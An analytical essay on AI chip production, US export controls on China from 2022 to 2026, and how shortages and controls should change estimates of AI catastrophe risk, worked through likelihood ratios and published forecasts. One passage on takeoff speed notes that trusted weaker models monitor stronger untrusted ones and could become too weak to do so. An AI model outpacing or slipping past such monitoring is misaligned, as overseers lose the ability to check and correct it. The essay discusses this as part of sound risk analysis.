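# Chip supply shocks and export controls as evidence about AI catastrophe risk

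## AI chips, supply shocks and export controls since 2020

AI chips are processors built to train and run large artificial intelligence models. Nvidia's H100 is the best-known example, and Huawei's Ascend series is the main Chinese one. Developers connect thousands of these chips in data centres. The chips provide computing power, or compute, which is one of the three technical inputs to an AI system, alongside data and algorithms. Developers need a great deal of compute to work at the frontier, the capability level of the best AI models at a given date.

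Supply shocks and export controls have both disturbed the supply of AI chips since 2020. A supply shock is an unplanned fall in the supply of chips or of something needed to make them. An export control is a government rule that bans selling goods, software or services to certain countries or users, or requires a licence to do so. The controls that matter most for AI are American, and most of them concern China.

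Some researchers think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Anyone estimating the probability of this has to decide whether news about chips should change the estimate. Fewer chips probably mean slower AI progress, so the news is evidence about timing. Whether it is evidence about anything else depends on how firms make chips and what governments have done about them.

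### How an AI chip is made

An AI chip starts as a design that specifies tens of billions of transistors (microscopic switches) and the wiring between them. Engineers draw it up with specialised software, mostly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. Nvidia leads the design of AI chips by a wide margin. Nvidia (2026) reported data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion for the three months to 26 July 2026, up 117% on a year earlier. AMD competes with it directly, while Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centres. A newcomer would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars before it had its first chip, then win over programmers who have spent well over a decade writing software for Nvidia's products.

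Nvidia owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a contract manufacturer that makes most of the world's advanced AI processors. TSMC builds chips in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it, and other machines etch away or deposit material along the pattern. The process takes months, and a small error at any point can ruin a chip. A manufacturer's skill therefore lies largely in its yield, the share of chips that work, which improves with practice. TSMC's yield wins it orders, and filling those orders gives it more practice. A rival would also need roughly $20 billion for each leading-edge factory. Samsung and Intel have spent years trying to catch up.

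The finest layers of advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that print with it. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors instead of lenses. It makes the light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of tin droplets a second. ASML and its suppliers took roughly two decades to turn this into a product.

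A fast processor sits idle while it waits for data. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips joined by vertical connections and placed right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. Changxin Memory Technologies leads China's efforts to develop its own, according to *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a survey by the US Congressional Research Service.

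The last step is packaging, which is relatively cheap for ordinary chips. For AI chips, it means mounting the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a base with wiring fine enough to carry data between them at full speed. TSMC does much of this packaging too, so one company handles two of the hardest steps.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe the whole chip supply chain as highly inelastic, meaning that output responds slowly when demand rises. Trouble at one firm can therefore hold back the world's supply. The same concentration also gives governments a way to exert control. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms, because officials can detect large data centres, count chips and stop people from obtaining them. Two countries also control about 90% of the computing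 power behind frontier systems, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) in *Sovereign by necessity?*.

The London think tank Chatham House doubts that export controls will stay effective. Its *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smugglers already get around the rules and that developers now get more capability from the same hardware. The main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built a competitive model under the controls. The comment also concedes that the controls appear to limit Chinese companies' compute, which weakens its case considerably. Better algorithms help developers get more from the chips they have, but a developer with more chips can use the same algorithms.

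### Shortages

- 2020–2023: Demand for electronics rose during the COVID-19 pandemic, factories closed for spells, and carmakers that had cancelled chip orders tried to renew them all at once. The cars mostly lacked older and cheaper kinds of chip, so the episode bears only loosely on AI.
- From 2023: Demand for AI chips jumped after the release of ChatGPT and outran TSMC's capacity for advanced packaging. For a time packaging, more than fabrication, limited how many of Nvidia's best chips reached buyers.
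- 2026: Memory chips ran short, and so did helium, a gas that chip factories use for cooling.

Shortages caused by high demand and shortages caused by lost supply are both reported as scarcity, but only the second kind clearly slows AI developers down. Woodward and Rogoyski trace the recent shortages of AI processors and memory to extraordinary demand from AI development. In such a shortage, buyers can't get all the chips they want, but the number in use may still be growing faster than ever. Nvidia's revenue more than doubled in the year to July 2026. A loss of helium is a supply shock in the strict sense, because it can reduce the number of chips factories can make.

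### Export controls

The US government can decide whom TSMC and ASML supply, even though neither company is American. It does this partly through the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some. In May 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service, the government extended the rule to any firm that used such technology to make chips for Huawei. For chipmaking machinery, it has also negotiated matching restrictions with Japan and the Netherlands.

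In 2022, the United States shifted from export controls on a single company to controls on an entire country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, issued most of the rules that followed.

- 7 October 2022: The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), required licences to sell China high-end AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. The equipment rules applied at once and the chip rules from 21 October.
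- 17 October 2023: Nvidia had by then slowed the links between its chips to create versions that it could still sell in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), dropped link speed as a test and added a limit on performance density, which caught those versions.
- 2 December 2024: The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and 24 types of manufacturing equipment. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, whose members cannot receive controlled goods without a licence.
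- 13 January 2025: The AI diffusion rule took effect, by the date that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) entered in the Federal Register, which published the rule two days later. It exempted 18 partner countries, capped the compute that most others could buy and kept a presumption of denial for China; the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also lists a new control on the weights (the learned numerical parameters) of certain advanced models.
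- 9 April 2025: The government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip that the company had designed to fall within the 2023 limits. Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.
- 13 May 2025: Two days before companies had to start complying with the diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), withdrew it and told its staff not to enforce it.
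- 14 July 2025: Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant H20 licences after all, as Fortune (2025) reported the next morning. Approval came in August, on terms that gave the government 15% of the proceeds.
- 8 December 2025: President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, a date that the legal news site JD Supra confirms. The government would take 25%, which it later arranged to collect as an import tariff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).
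- 15 January 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), put that decision into law. Applications to export H200-class chips to China moved from presumed denial to case-by-case review.
- 19 November 2026: A new rule required licences for chips in data centres abroad that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. It also formally removed most of the diffusion rule, which until then had stayed on the books unenforced, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

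The law firm Morrison Foerster sees a long-term trend towards tighter control, "albeit in fits and starts". That is a fair description of the whole period, but it fits 2025 and 2026 less well, because the government then relaxed its rules on selling some chips to China directly while tightening others.

Shortages and export controls also interact. Under the January 2026 rule, an exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from products for American users. Shipments of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of the maker's shipments of that chip to U.S. customers. These conditions restrict little when chips are plentiful, but in a shortage they could block exports that the rule otherwise appears to permit.

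A change in export rules does not necessarily change how many chips reach China. Nvidia earned only about $60 million from H20 sales under the licences of August 2025. On 24 February 2026, more than two months after the president's announcement, a Commerce Department official told Congress that the company had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

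### Effect and evidence

The H200 approval changed almost nothing in its first months. It is still some evidence of how the US government was already weighing its lead in capability over China, measured in time, against revenue and trade.

An export control might make the world somewhat safer, while news of it gives people reason to think the world was more dangerous than they had supposed. Similarly, when a doctor sends a patient for an urgent scan, the scan improves the patient's prospects because early treatment works better. But the patient is right to worry more than before, because doctors tend to order urgent scans when they suspect something serious.

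How much to worry depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an event is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. If doctors order a scan for 60% of patients who have a dangerous condition and 20% of those who do not, the ratio is 3. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds. A patient who had a 10% chance of the condition, or odds of 1 to 9, has odds of 3 to 9, or a 25% chance, once a doctor orders the scan. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however dramatic the event.

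Readers of the October 2022 rule disagreed about its evidential value within days. *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, a forum post by poppinfresh (2022), relayed the view of Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that the Biden administration "believes the hype about the transformative potential of AI". Charles He, a commenter, thought this misleading if it meant that officials expected AI to remake the world. Almost everyone believes that AI is the future in some ordinary business sense, and that belief could account for the talk of transformation. In terms of likelihood ratios, the objection is that officials with modest expectations of AI might have written much the same rule, so the ratio is close to 1. The objection counts against the stronger reading of Allen's remark, but not against the weaker claim that Washington now cared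 enough about AI to accept large costs for its own chip industry.

Geoffrey Miller, another commenter on poppinfresh's post, expected China to take the rule as a sign that the United States saw itself in an AI arms race, and to invest more in AI as a result. If he was right, the rule signalled something about American intentions in 2022 and, by doing so, changed Chinese intentions afterwards. An outside observer would need to count both, but could easily count one of them twice.

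A likelihood ratio also depends on which two hypotheses are being compared. The October 2023 update is decent evidence that Washington was serious about its 2022 rule, because a government that did not care could have left Nvidia's modified chips alone. It is almost no evidence on whether Chinese firms could learn to make such chips themselves. The H200 approval is harder to interpret. It would be unsurprising from a government that put revenue ahead of its lead, but some supporters of looser controls argue that sales keep Chinese firms dependent on American suppliers, and a government that accepted this argument might have approved the chip to protect its lead.

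A chip shortage or an export control could change an estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe partly by changing when we expect AI to be able to do most research and other intellectual work, and so be capable of causing a catastrophe. These events might also be evidence about how hard states and companies are racing, which actors will reach the frontier and how far apart they will be, and whether governments can in practice track and limit compute.

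## The view that chip shocks only change when powerful AI arrives

An earthquake in Taiwan could ruin thousands of half-finished wafers and delay deliveries of AI chips for months. It would not be evidence about whether engineers can align AI, which means getting it to pursue the goals its developers intend, or about whether the United States and China are inclined to race each other. An earthquake is equally likely whether alignment is easy or hard, so the likelihood ratio is 1. It should therefore change estimates of catastrophe risk only if it changes when AI becomes capable of causing a catastrophe.

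The timing-only view holds that chip supply shocks and export controls change when powerful AI arrives but provide no other evidence about risk. This is most convincing for accidents, such as an earthquake or a breakdown at a helium plant. Export controls are a harder case because governments choose them, and choices are usually evidence about the people who make them. Supporters can answer that everybody already knew the United States and China were competing over AI, so another control adds little evidence. If so, we should treat a control much like an earthquake that removes the same number of chips.

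Chip events could still matter a good deal on this view, depending on how much safer or more dangerous a later arrival of powerful AI would be.

### The sum over arrival dates

To estimate total risk, divide the future into periods. For each period t, multiply the probability that powerful AI arrives in it by the probability of a catastrophe if it does, then add up the results:

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(arrival in t) × P(catastrophe | arrival in t)

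The vertical bar means "given". The formula is a standard rule of probability. The timing-only view adds the claim that a chip shock changes the first factor, the arrival probabilities, but not the second. The second factor, listed period by period, is a schedule of how dangerous arrival would be at different dates.

In September 2022, the forecaster Eli Lifland asked readers of two online forums for such a schedule and posted one as an example (elifland, 2022, *Forecasting thread*). He called his numbers exploratory. They are now four years old and one of the periods is over, so they serve here only to show how the arithmetic works. They concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the post does not define, and "existential catastrophe", which usually covers a little more than extinction or loss of control.

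| Arrival of AGI | Chance of arrival | Risk if it arrives then | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65 points |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.80 points |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.40 points |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.50 points |
| Later or never | 38% | 45% | 17.10 points |
| Total | 100% | | 50.45 points |

The last row was originally labeled "After 2060", but the chances add up to 100%, so the row must also include the possibility that AGI never arrives. AGI that never arrives can't cause a catastrophe, so 45% is somewhat too high for that row.

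Suppose a supply shock moves 5 percentage points of probability from 2025–2030 to 2030–2040. The chance of arrival in the earlier period falls from 8% to 3%, and its contribution to total risk falls from 4.80 points to 1.80. The chance for the later period rises from 28% to 33%, and its contribution rises from 15.40 points to 18.15. Total risk falls from 50.45% to 50.20%, a drop of 0.25 points. Multiplying the probability moved (5%) by the difference in risk between the two periods (5 points) gives the same answer more quickly.

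That is a tiny effect from a large shock, since five points is more than half of the eight that elifland gave to the late 2020s. Moving all eight would lower total risk by only 0.4 points, far less than the uncertainty in any of the numbers used to calculate it.

The more probability a forecaster puts on powerful AI arriving soon, the more a chip shock can shift to later years. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. The project defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The milestone is narrower than the ability to do most intellectual work, but the earlier dates suggest that the forecaster who gave the late 2020s 8% would now consider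 that low. If someone gave that period 50% and kept the same risk schedule, a shock that pushed 20 percentage points into the 2030s would lower total risk by 1 percentage point.

The wide periods also distort the effect of a delay. Postponing arrival from 2031 to 2036 doesn't change the sum, but postponing it from December 2029 to January 2030 has the full effect of moving to a later period. One remedy is to assume that arrival is equally likely in every year of a period. Delaying all remaining possible arrival dates by one year would then move 1.6 percentage points of probability out of the late 2020s, 2.8 out of the 2030s and 1.25 out of 2040–2060. The risk is 5 points lower for arrival in the next period, so the total falls by about 0.28 points.

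### Why a later arrival might be safer

Extra time improves safety only if people use it, most obviously for alignment research. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field) built that year would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Each further year of alignment research might lower that chance by about 1 percentage point, which implies that solving alignment would take roughly 50 years.

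The straight line is a compromise between reasons for progress to slow and reasons for it to speed up. Researchers solve the easier problems first, which should slow progress. But the field also grows, and as superintelligence gets closer, researchers can be more confident that they are experimenting on the right kind of system. McAleese stresses that both the starting level and the rate are very uncertain.

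*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. The two later dates allow 8 and 18 more years of progress in fields such as mathematics, cybersecurity and philosophy, and some of that progress may help with aligning or governing AI. Governments and philanthropists also have more time to notice the danger and spend money on reducing it.

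Forethought also expects takeoff to be slower if it happens later. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human abilities. Its speed matters because the most practical safeguards use weaker, trusted AI models to monitor stronger, untrusted ones. If capabilities jump, the trusted models may be too weak to monitor the stronger ones, and officials have less time to react.

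If all of this is right, it is a little surprising that the risk in the 2022 forecast falls so slowly. The explanation lies in how elifland divided up the 50% chance of success:

- 10 points come from worlds where alignment turns out to be fairly easy. The date hardly matters there.
- 20 points come from worlds where people solve alignment mainly through hard technical work. More time helps, although a later arrival could leave researchers with less time to study powerful systems before the dangerous ones appear.
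- 20 points come from worlds where technical work succeeds with a lot of help from coordination to slow AI down. A later date might bring more warning signs, but it might also put developers who do not care about alignment in the lead.

Only the middle group gives a fairly clear reason to prefer delay, and even that comes with a qualification.

### Why it might not be

Hardware keeps getting cheaper, which is the main reason to doubt that a later arrival of powerful AI would be safer. The first superintelligence might need a budget that only a few companies or states can afford. If nobody builds it then, chips will keep improving and more groups will be able to afford to try. McAleese calls this abundance of cheap, powerful hardware an overhang. In the worst case, anyone with a personal computer could build a superintelligence. Small teams may have no money for safety staff, and it is harder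 to monitor many developers and get them to agree.

The overhang argument is a good one against some delays, but it is weak against delays caused by a chip shortage. An overhang builds up when hardware runs ahead of its use, and a shortage holds back the hardware itself. McAleese suggests slowing hardware progress to gain time for alignment research while keeping the likely builders few, visible and well funded. A supporter of the timing-only view can therefore reasonably claim that a chip shock is one of the safer ways for AI to be delayed.

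Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that hardware and algorithms could keep improving during a pause in AI development, and that AI might advance explosively once the pause ended. A chip shortage mostly removes the hardware part of this worry, but researchers can still develop better training methods. When the factories recovered, developers could apply those methods to a large delivery of new chips all at once. The jump would probably be smaller than after a deliberate pause, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas, but it would still undo some of the safety gained from the delay.

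The value of extra time also depends on when it comes. Bostrom expects moderate safety progress before AGI exists, since researchers cannot yet examine the system itself. Once AGI exists, he expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, perhaps another year of fast progress, and then a slowdown as the remaining problems get harder. A chip shortage that postpones AGI adds time to the earlier, less productive stage. A shortage that began just after developers had built AGI could help more, if it slowed the system's spread through the economy and left enough chips for testing.

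Another reason for doubt, according to Forethought, is that today's methods may be unusually safe. Developers first train current models on human writing, which gives the models a detailed grasp of human values. A system that had learned from scratch to win strategy games would lack that. If powerful AI arrives soon, it will probably come from today's methods, whereas a long delay gives developers time to move to less safe ones. Forethought still concludes that risk is quite likely to be lower on longer timelines. The objection seems even weaker for chip shocks, because it is strongest for delays of decades.

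Some other arguments against delay concern risks besides an AI catastrophe. McAleese points out that delaying superintelligence also delays the protection an aligned one could provide against asteroids, nuclear war and engineered diseases. Dangers that build up steadily, such as asteroids and nuclear war, add only about 0.003 percentage points of existential risk a year, roughly a 300th of what a year of alignment research might remove. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, McAleese puts the combined risk from dangerous new technologies much higher, at about 8% this century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. Forethought worries that a long delay would give authoritarian governments, especially China's, more control over the future. These risks could make a delay bad overall, but they do not make an AI catastrophe more likely in any given period, so they do not belong in the sum.

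### Steeper schedules

The quarter-point result depends heavily on how fast risk falls the later AGI arrives. The forecasting website Metaculus turned the 2022 thread into a question, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on…* (2022), and the risk in its forecasts falls much faster. The forecast risk is 50% if AGI arrives before 2025 or in 2025–2030, 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040–2060 and 15% for the rest of the century.

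With these risks and the arrival probabilities from the table, total risk is about 22.0%. Moving the same 5 points of arrival probability from the late 2020s to the 2030s lowers total risk by 1.1 points, because the risks in the two periods differ by 22 points instead of 5. This reduction is 1/20 of the total risk, compared with 1/200 on the schedule that elifland posted.

There are reasons not to rely heavily on the steeper figures. AGI that arrives on 1 January 2030 can't plausibly be 22 percentage points safer than AGI that arrives a day earlier, so some of the drop must come from grouping a gradual decline into a few wide periods. The Metaculus question also stays open until 2125, so forecasters are unlikely to learn how accurate they were.

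Over the roughly seven and a half years from the middle of the late 2020s to the middle of the 2030s, risk falls by about 0.7 points a year for elifland, 1 point a year for McAleese and 2.9 points a year on Metaculus. Risk falls in all three forecasts, but the fastest rate is about four times the slowest.

Bostrom, who counts only human extinction, uses a curve instead of a straight line. Risk starts at p₀ and falls by the same fraction g every year, so that after t years it is p₀ × (1 − g)^t. This has a convenient consequence for the sum over arrival dates. If a shock delays every possible arrival by d years, each term shrinks by the same factor, and so does the total:

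new risk = old risk × (1 − g)^d

The proportional change in risk does not depend on the arrival probabilities. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2050 should lower their risk estimates by the same proportion if they agree on the length of the delay and on g, the share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year. For example, if the risk is 50%, a one-year delay lowers it to 49% when g is 2% and to 45% when g is 10%.

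The size of the timing effect therefore depends on how long a loss of chips delays AI and how quickly safety improves in the meantime. Nobody has measured the rate of safety improvement, and Bostrom tries a wide range of values for it. A one-year delay could plausibly lower the risk by a fraction of a percentage point or by several points. But as long as the risk is lower the later AI arrives, a loss of chips reduces it, whatever caused the loss.

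### What the view has to assume

In the notation of the sum, the timing-only view requires that

P(catastrophe | arrival in t, chip event) = P(catastrophe | arrival in t)

On this view, if we know that powerful AI arrives in 2032, learning that a chip shock delayed it from 2029 should not change how dangerous we think it is. This holds only if the cause of the delay is independent of everything else that affects the risk, including how hard alignment is, how careful developers are and how governments treat one another.

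Even an earthquake does not quite meet this condition. People who retire at 70 are probably healthier, on average, than people who retire at 60, because poor health forces many people to stop early. But a clerical error that keeps someone at work for ten more years would not necessarily make that person healthier. A schedule of risk by arrival date has the same weakness, because it combines the effect of time on risk with what a late arrival would suggest about the world.

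Forethought expects a slower takeoff if AI arrives later, partly because AI that is hard to improve will both arrive late and advance slowly. An earthquake would delay AI without making it any harder to improve. AI delayed from 2029 to 2032 by an earthquake would therefore resemble the AI of 2029 with three more years of safety work behind it, and it might take off just as fast. To that extent, the calculation overstates the earthquake's benefit.

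The error can also go in the opposite direction. In some worlds where AI arrives late, something has gone wrong, such as an accident followed by a ban that only some countries obey. Those worlds raise the average risk for late arrival, but an earthquake doesn't cause them.

Someone who holds the timing-only view would do better to ask how much safer the same developers would be with one more year to prepare. McAleese's estimate of 1 point a year is rough, but it answers that question more directly than a schedule of risk by arrival date, because it describes the effect of an extra year of alignment research.

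The condition is much harder for an export control to meet, because a government's reasons for restricting chips would have to be unrelated to how it will behave when powerful AI arrives. If war destroyed TSMC's factories, anyone who held strictly to the timing-only view would have to count the war as good news about AI risk.

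## The view that they also reveal how dangerous the situation is

A war that destroyed TSMC's factories would be a reason to expect powerful AI to arrive later, but also in worse conditions. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* lists war among the factors that could increase the risk from AI, apart from any effect on when it arrives. Two countries at war are unlikely to share safety research or agree on limits, and their armed forces would want whatever AI the remaining chips could run.

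The information view holds that chip events are evidence about how dangerous the arrival of powerful AI will be, whenever it comes. Export controls are the strongest support for this view, because governments impose them deliberately and despite the drawbacks. The government's own chip companies lose customers, its allies complain and the target may retaliate. A government that accepts this presumably thinks the other country's AI matters a great deal. Controls are also evidence of how well a government can restrict compute, since officials need to know which machines and components the other country can't replace, and they need foreign suppliers to cooperate. Unlike an earthquake, then, an export control reveals a government's beliefs about AI, its hostility towards a rival and its skill at restricting compute, all of which will probably still matter when powerful AI arrives.

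### The cause of a delay

Suppose a war wrecks the chip industry for a decade and powerful AI arrives in 2042. Forecasters who had said 2030 might still have understood the technology better than those who had correctly said 2042, because the delay would have had little to do with how hard AI is to build.

The forum post *Updating my AI timelines* separates these cases in advance. It forecasts transformative AI, which it links to growth in gross world product of more than 30%. The author admits that the overall forecast may look too long to many readers because it allows for "potential coordinated delays, unrelated catastrophes" and a 15% chance that the whole way of thinking is wrong. If nothing like that happens, the author would weakly bet on transformative AI before 2039.

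A late arrival could therefore come about in several ways, and they differ in how dangerous they are:

- AI was hard to build, in which case takeoff may be slow as well.
- Governments agreed to slow down. They have then shown that they can cooperate and enforce an agreement, and both skills would be useful again.
- A war or blockade cut off the chips. The countries that fought may still be hostile, and each may be rebuilding its AI industry as fast as it can.

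The date also affects who is likely to lead. If AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2035, Forethought still expects the United States to lead, but sees a substantial possibility that China will, especially if it has built its own chip supply chain. Other companies or a government project might also have overtaken today's leading American developers by then. A chip event can help show which of these scenarios is happening.

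Even a war over Taiwan would be ambiguous evidence about AI risk until we knew what caused it. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that one could easily start before either side takes AGI very seriously, in which case it would be weak evidence of a race to build AGI.

This argument can be abused, because anyone whose forecast fails can say that the forecast was sound and something got in the way. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, a sceptical post about the effective altruism movement, predicts that believers will say AI was on the expected path until safety measures held it back. Chip shocks and export controls are less open to this abuse than most causes of delay, because governments publish export controls on a known date and companies report lost sales and production. Critics can ask a forecaster who blames a chip shock how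 many chips it removed and how long that should have delayed AI. A claim that the general influence of safety advocates delayed AI is much harder to check.

### Adding the state of the world to the sum

The sum over arrival dates needs one more variable to express the information view. Let s stand for the state of the world, meaning everything apart from the date that affects the risk: how hard countries are racing, who leads, how well governments can control compute, how difficult alignment is. Then

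P(catastrophe) = Σₛ P(s) × Σₜ P(arrival in t | s) × P(catastrophe | arrival in t, s)

The inner sum is the old calculation, done for each state. The outer sum weights each result by that state's probability and adds them up.

A chip event can change this total in two places. It can change P(arrival in t | s), by removing chips and so delaying AI within each state. It can also change P(s), if the event was more probable in some states than in others. For an event E, the new probability of a state is

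P(s | E) = P(s) × P(E | s) / P(E)

An earthquake changes only when AI arrives. A late arrival usually suggests a slower takeoff, but the calculation holds the state fixed, so it no longer counts a slower takeoff as a benefit of the earthquake.

An export control changes both. These invented figures show how the two effects compare. Suppose the race is equally likely to be hard or mild, and AI arrives either before 2032 or later. In both kinds of race, the probability of catastrophe is 4 percentage points lower if AI arrives later. Losing the chips raises the probability of later arrival by 20 percentage points.

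| State | Chance of arrival before 2032, without and with the loss of chips | Risk if AI arrives before 2032 | Risk if it arrives later | Total risk, without and with the loss of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard race | 60%, 40% | 40% | 36% | 38.4%, 37.6% |
| Mild race | 40%, 20% | 20% | 16% | 17.6%, 16.8% |

With no loss of chips, the average risk across the two states is 28.0%. If an earthquake removes the chips, it falls to 27.2%. Suppose instead that a government removes the same chips with an export control, causing the same delay, and that it had a 60% chance of doing so in a hard race and a 40% chance in a mild one. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the probability of a hard race rises from 50% to 60%. Total risk is then 0.6 × 37.6% + 0.4 × 16.8%, or about 29.3%, which is higher than with no loss of chips.

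In this example the two effects cancel when a control is about 1.17 times as probable in a hard race as in a mild one. This ratio is low because the example assumes that delay helps only a little. If later arrival were 10 points safer instead of 4, the ratio would have to exceed about 1.44 for the control to raise the estimate of risk. People who think extra time is very valuable can therefore treat a control as evidence of a hard race and still lower their estimate.

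If seeing a control raises the probability of a hard race, seeing none must lower it. With the same figures, an observer who expected a decision by the end of the year and saw no control should cut the probability of a hard race from 50% to 40%. Anyone who treats tighter controls as proof of racing and looser ones as proof of recklessness should be able to name a decision that would have been reassuring.

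### What readers inferred in October 2022

The forum discussion of the October 2022 rule shows that a single event can be evidence about many different things. In the opening post, poppinfresh (the username of Stephen Clare) quoted Gregory Allen, who drew an inference about what officials believed. That inference could point to higher or lower risk, because officials who take AI seriously may race harder but may also take its dangers seriously sooner.

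To Wei Dai, a commenter, the rule seemed to come from people who had worked out how to do the most damage to China's AI and chip industries with the least harm to everyone else. Wei Dai had not expected this after watching American policy on COVID, energy and money, and concluded that "pockets of competence" survived in the government. This is the most encouraging reading in the thread. If one office can find the points where a few suppliers control a technology, a similar office might one day be able to enforce limits on dangerous AI projects. But cutting off a rival is politically easier than restraining American companies, and a government that is good at the first may be unwilling to try the second.

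Geoffrey Miller expected Chinese leaders to read the rule as the announcement of an arms race. He had taught online classes at a Chinese university, where many students already considered competition over AI central to their country's strategy and saw learning about AI as something of a patriotic duty. Miller says he is far from an expert on China. His story slightly undermines his argument, because if the Chinese government shared the students' view, it learned little from the rule.

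Miller's effect belongs in a separate step, after the update on what the world was like when officials wrote the rule. In the invented example, learning of the control raised the probability that a hard race was already under way to 60%. If the control also turns a quarter of the remaining mild races into hard ones, the probability rises by 10 points to 70%, and the total risk becomes about 31.4%. This step already includes China's expected reaction, so a later Chinese announcement of more spending on AI is new evidence only if the amount is well above or below what was expected.

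The commenter aogara saw the rule as preparation for a possible war and thought it made one more likely. Clare was less sure, noting that the evidence on whether trade promotes peace is surprisingly mixed. Separating the two economies would give both sides less to lose from a break, which could encourage conflict. But if the danger comes when one great power overtakes another, a rule that delays China overtaking the United States might delay the danger too.

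aogara and Wei Dai had a similar disagreement about China's own abilities. aogara cited CodeGeeX, a Chinese language model comparable in size to GPT and trained entirely on Chinese processors, as a sign that substitutes for Nvidia's chips existed. Wei Dai replied that the processors were Huawei's Ascend 910, which TSMC had made and could no longer make for China, so the model was evidence of China's dependence on TSMC.

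Commenters in the thread also disagreed about whether it matters which country gets ahead. One of them, aogara, thought slowing China was good because OpenAI and DeepMind had invested seriously in safety and American officials seemed easier to persuade of the danger. Another, ofer, asked what evidence there was that China's government cared less, and cited the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, whose 2019 principles called for avoiding a "malicious AI race" and for continuous research on the risks of superintelligence. Principles are easy to publish, so they don't prove much about behaviour, but these are enough to show that one can't simply assume a larger American lead makes the world safer.

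A commenter called Sharmake doubted that any of this mattered in the long term, arguing that the outcome depends on whether humans can align AI at all and that the difference between American and Chinese values is mostly irrelevant. Thomas Kwa answered that the number of competitors, their care and competence, and the level of conflict between them all affect whether anyone aligns AI successfully. Kwa's argument is better, since a developer in a hurry is more likely to release a system before its safety researchers have finished. Kwa sensibly added that these factors push in different directions and that pointing them out does not settle whether their net effect is good or bad.

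### Mixed motives

Charles He objected to Allen's reading, arguing that ordinary enthusiasm for AI could explain the 2022 rule without any belief that AI would remake the world. Clare's summary of Allen, in the same thread, supports this objection with a practical reason for the rule's breadth that He did not mention. The United States had already banned chip sales to China's military, but the ban did not work because the line between military and civilian organisations in China is deliberately blurred. Officials could not tell the buyers apart, so they barred sales of the best chips to all of them. A government worried about missiles and surveillance would have had reason to do that even if it expected AI to be no more than a useful military technology.

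The controls also had foreign policy motives. aogara thought the change was well warranted under conventional American strategy, because decades of trade had not made China more democratic, less abusive of human rights or less aggressive. Money has clearly mattered too since 2025, as the government has approved chip sales in exchange for a share of the proceeds. A control that officials might trade away for revenue or a better tariff deal is weaker evidence about AI than one they would keep whatever they were offered.

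The sceptic's claim is that, with so many other motives available, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A simple model shows how many other motives that takes. Suppose that ordinary motives would produce a control with probability m, whether the AI race is hard or mild. In a hard race, fear of losing it would also produce the control with probability b, independently of the other motives. The control then has probability m in a mild race and m + (1 − m)b in a hard one, which gives

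likelihood ratio = 1 + b(1 − m) / m

If b is 40%, the ratio is 2.6 when m is 20%, 1.4 when m is 50% and 1.1 when m is 80%. Other motives weaken the signal, but they erase it only if they would certainly have produced the control or if fear of losing the race would never have done so. In the earlier example, where the two effects cancelled at a ratio of 1.17, the sceptic would need m above about 71% for the control to count as good news overall.

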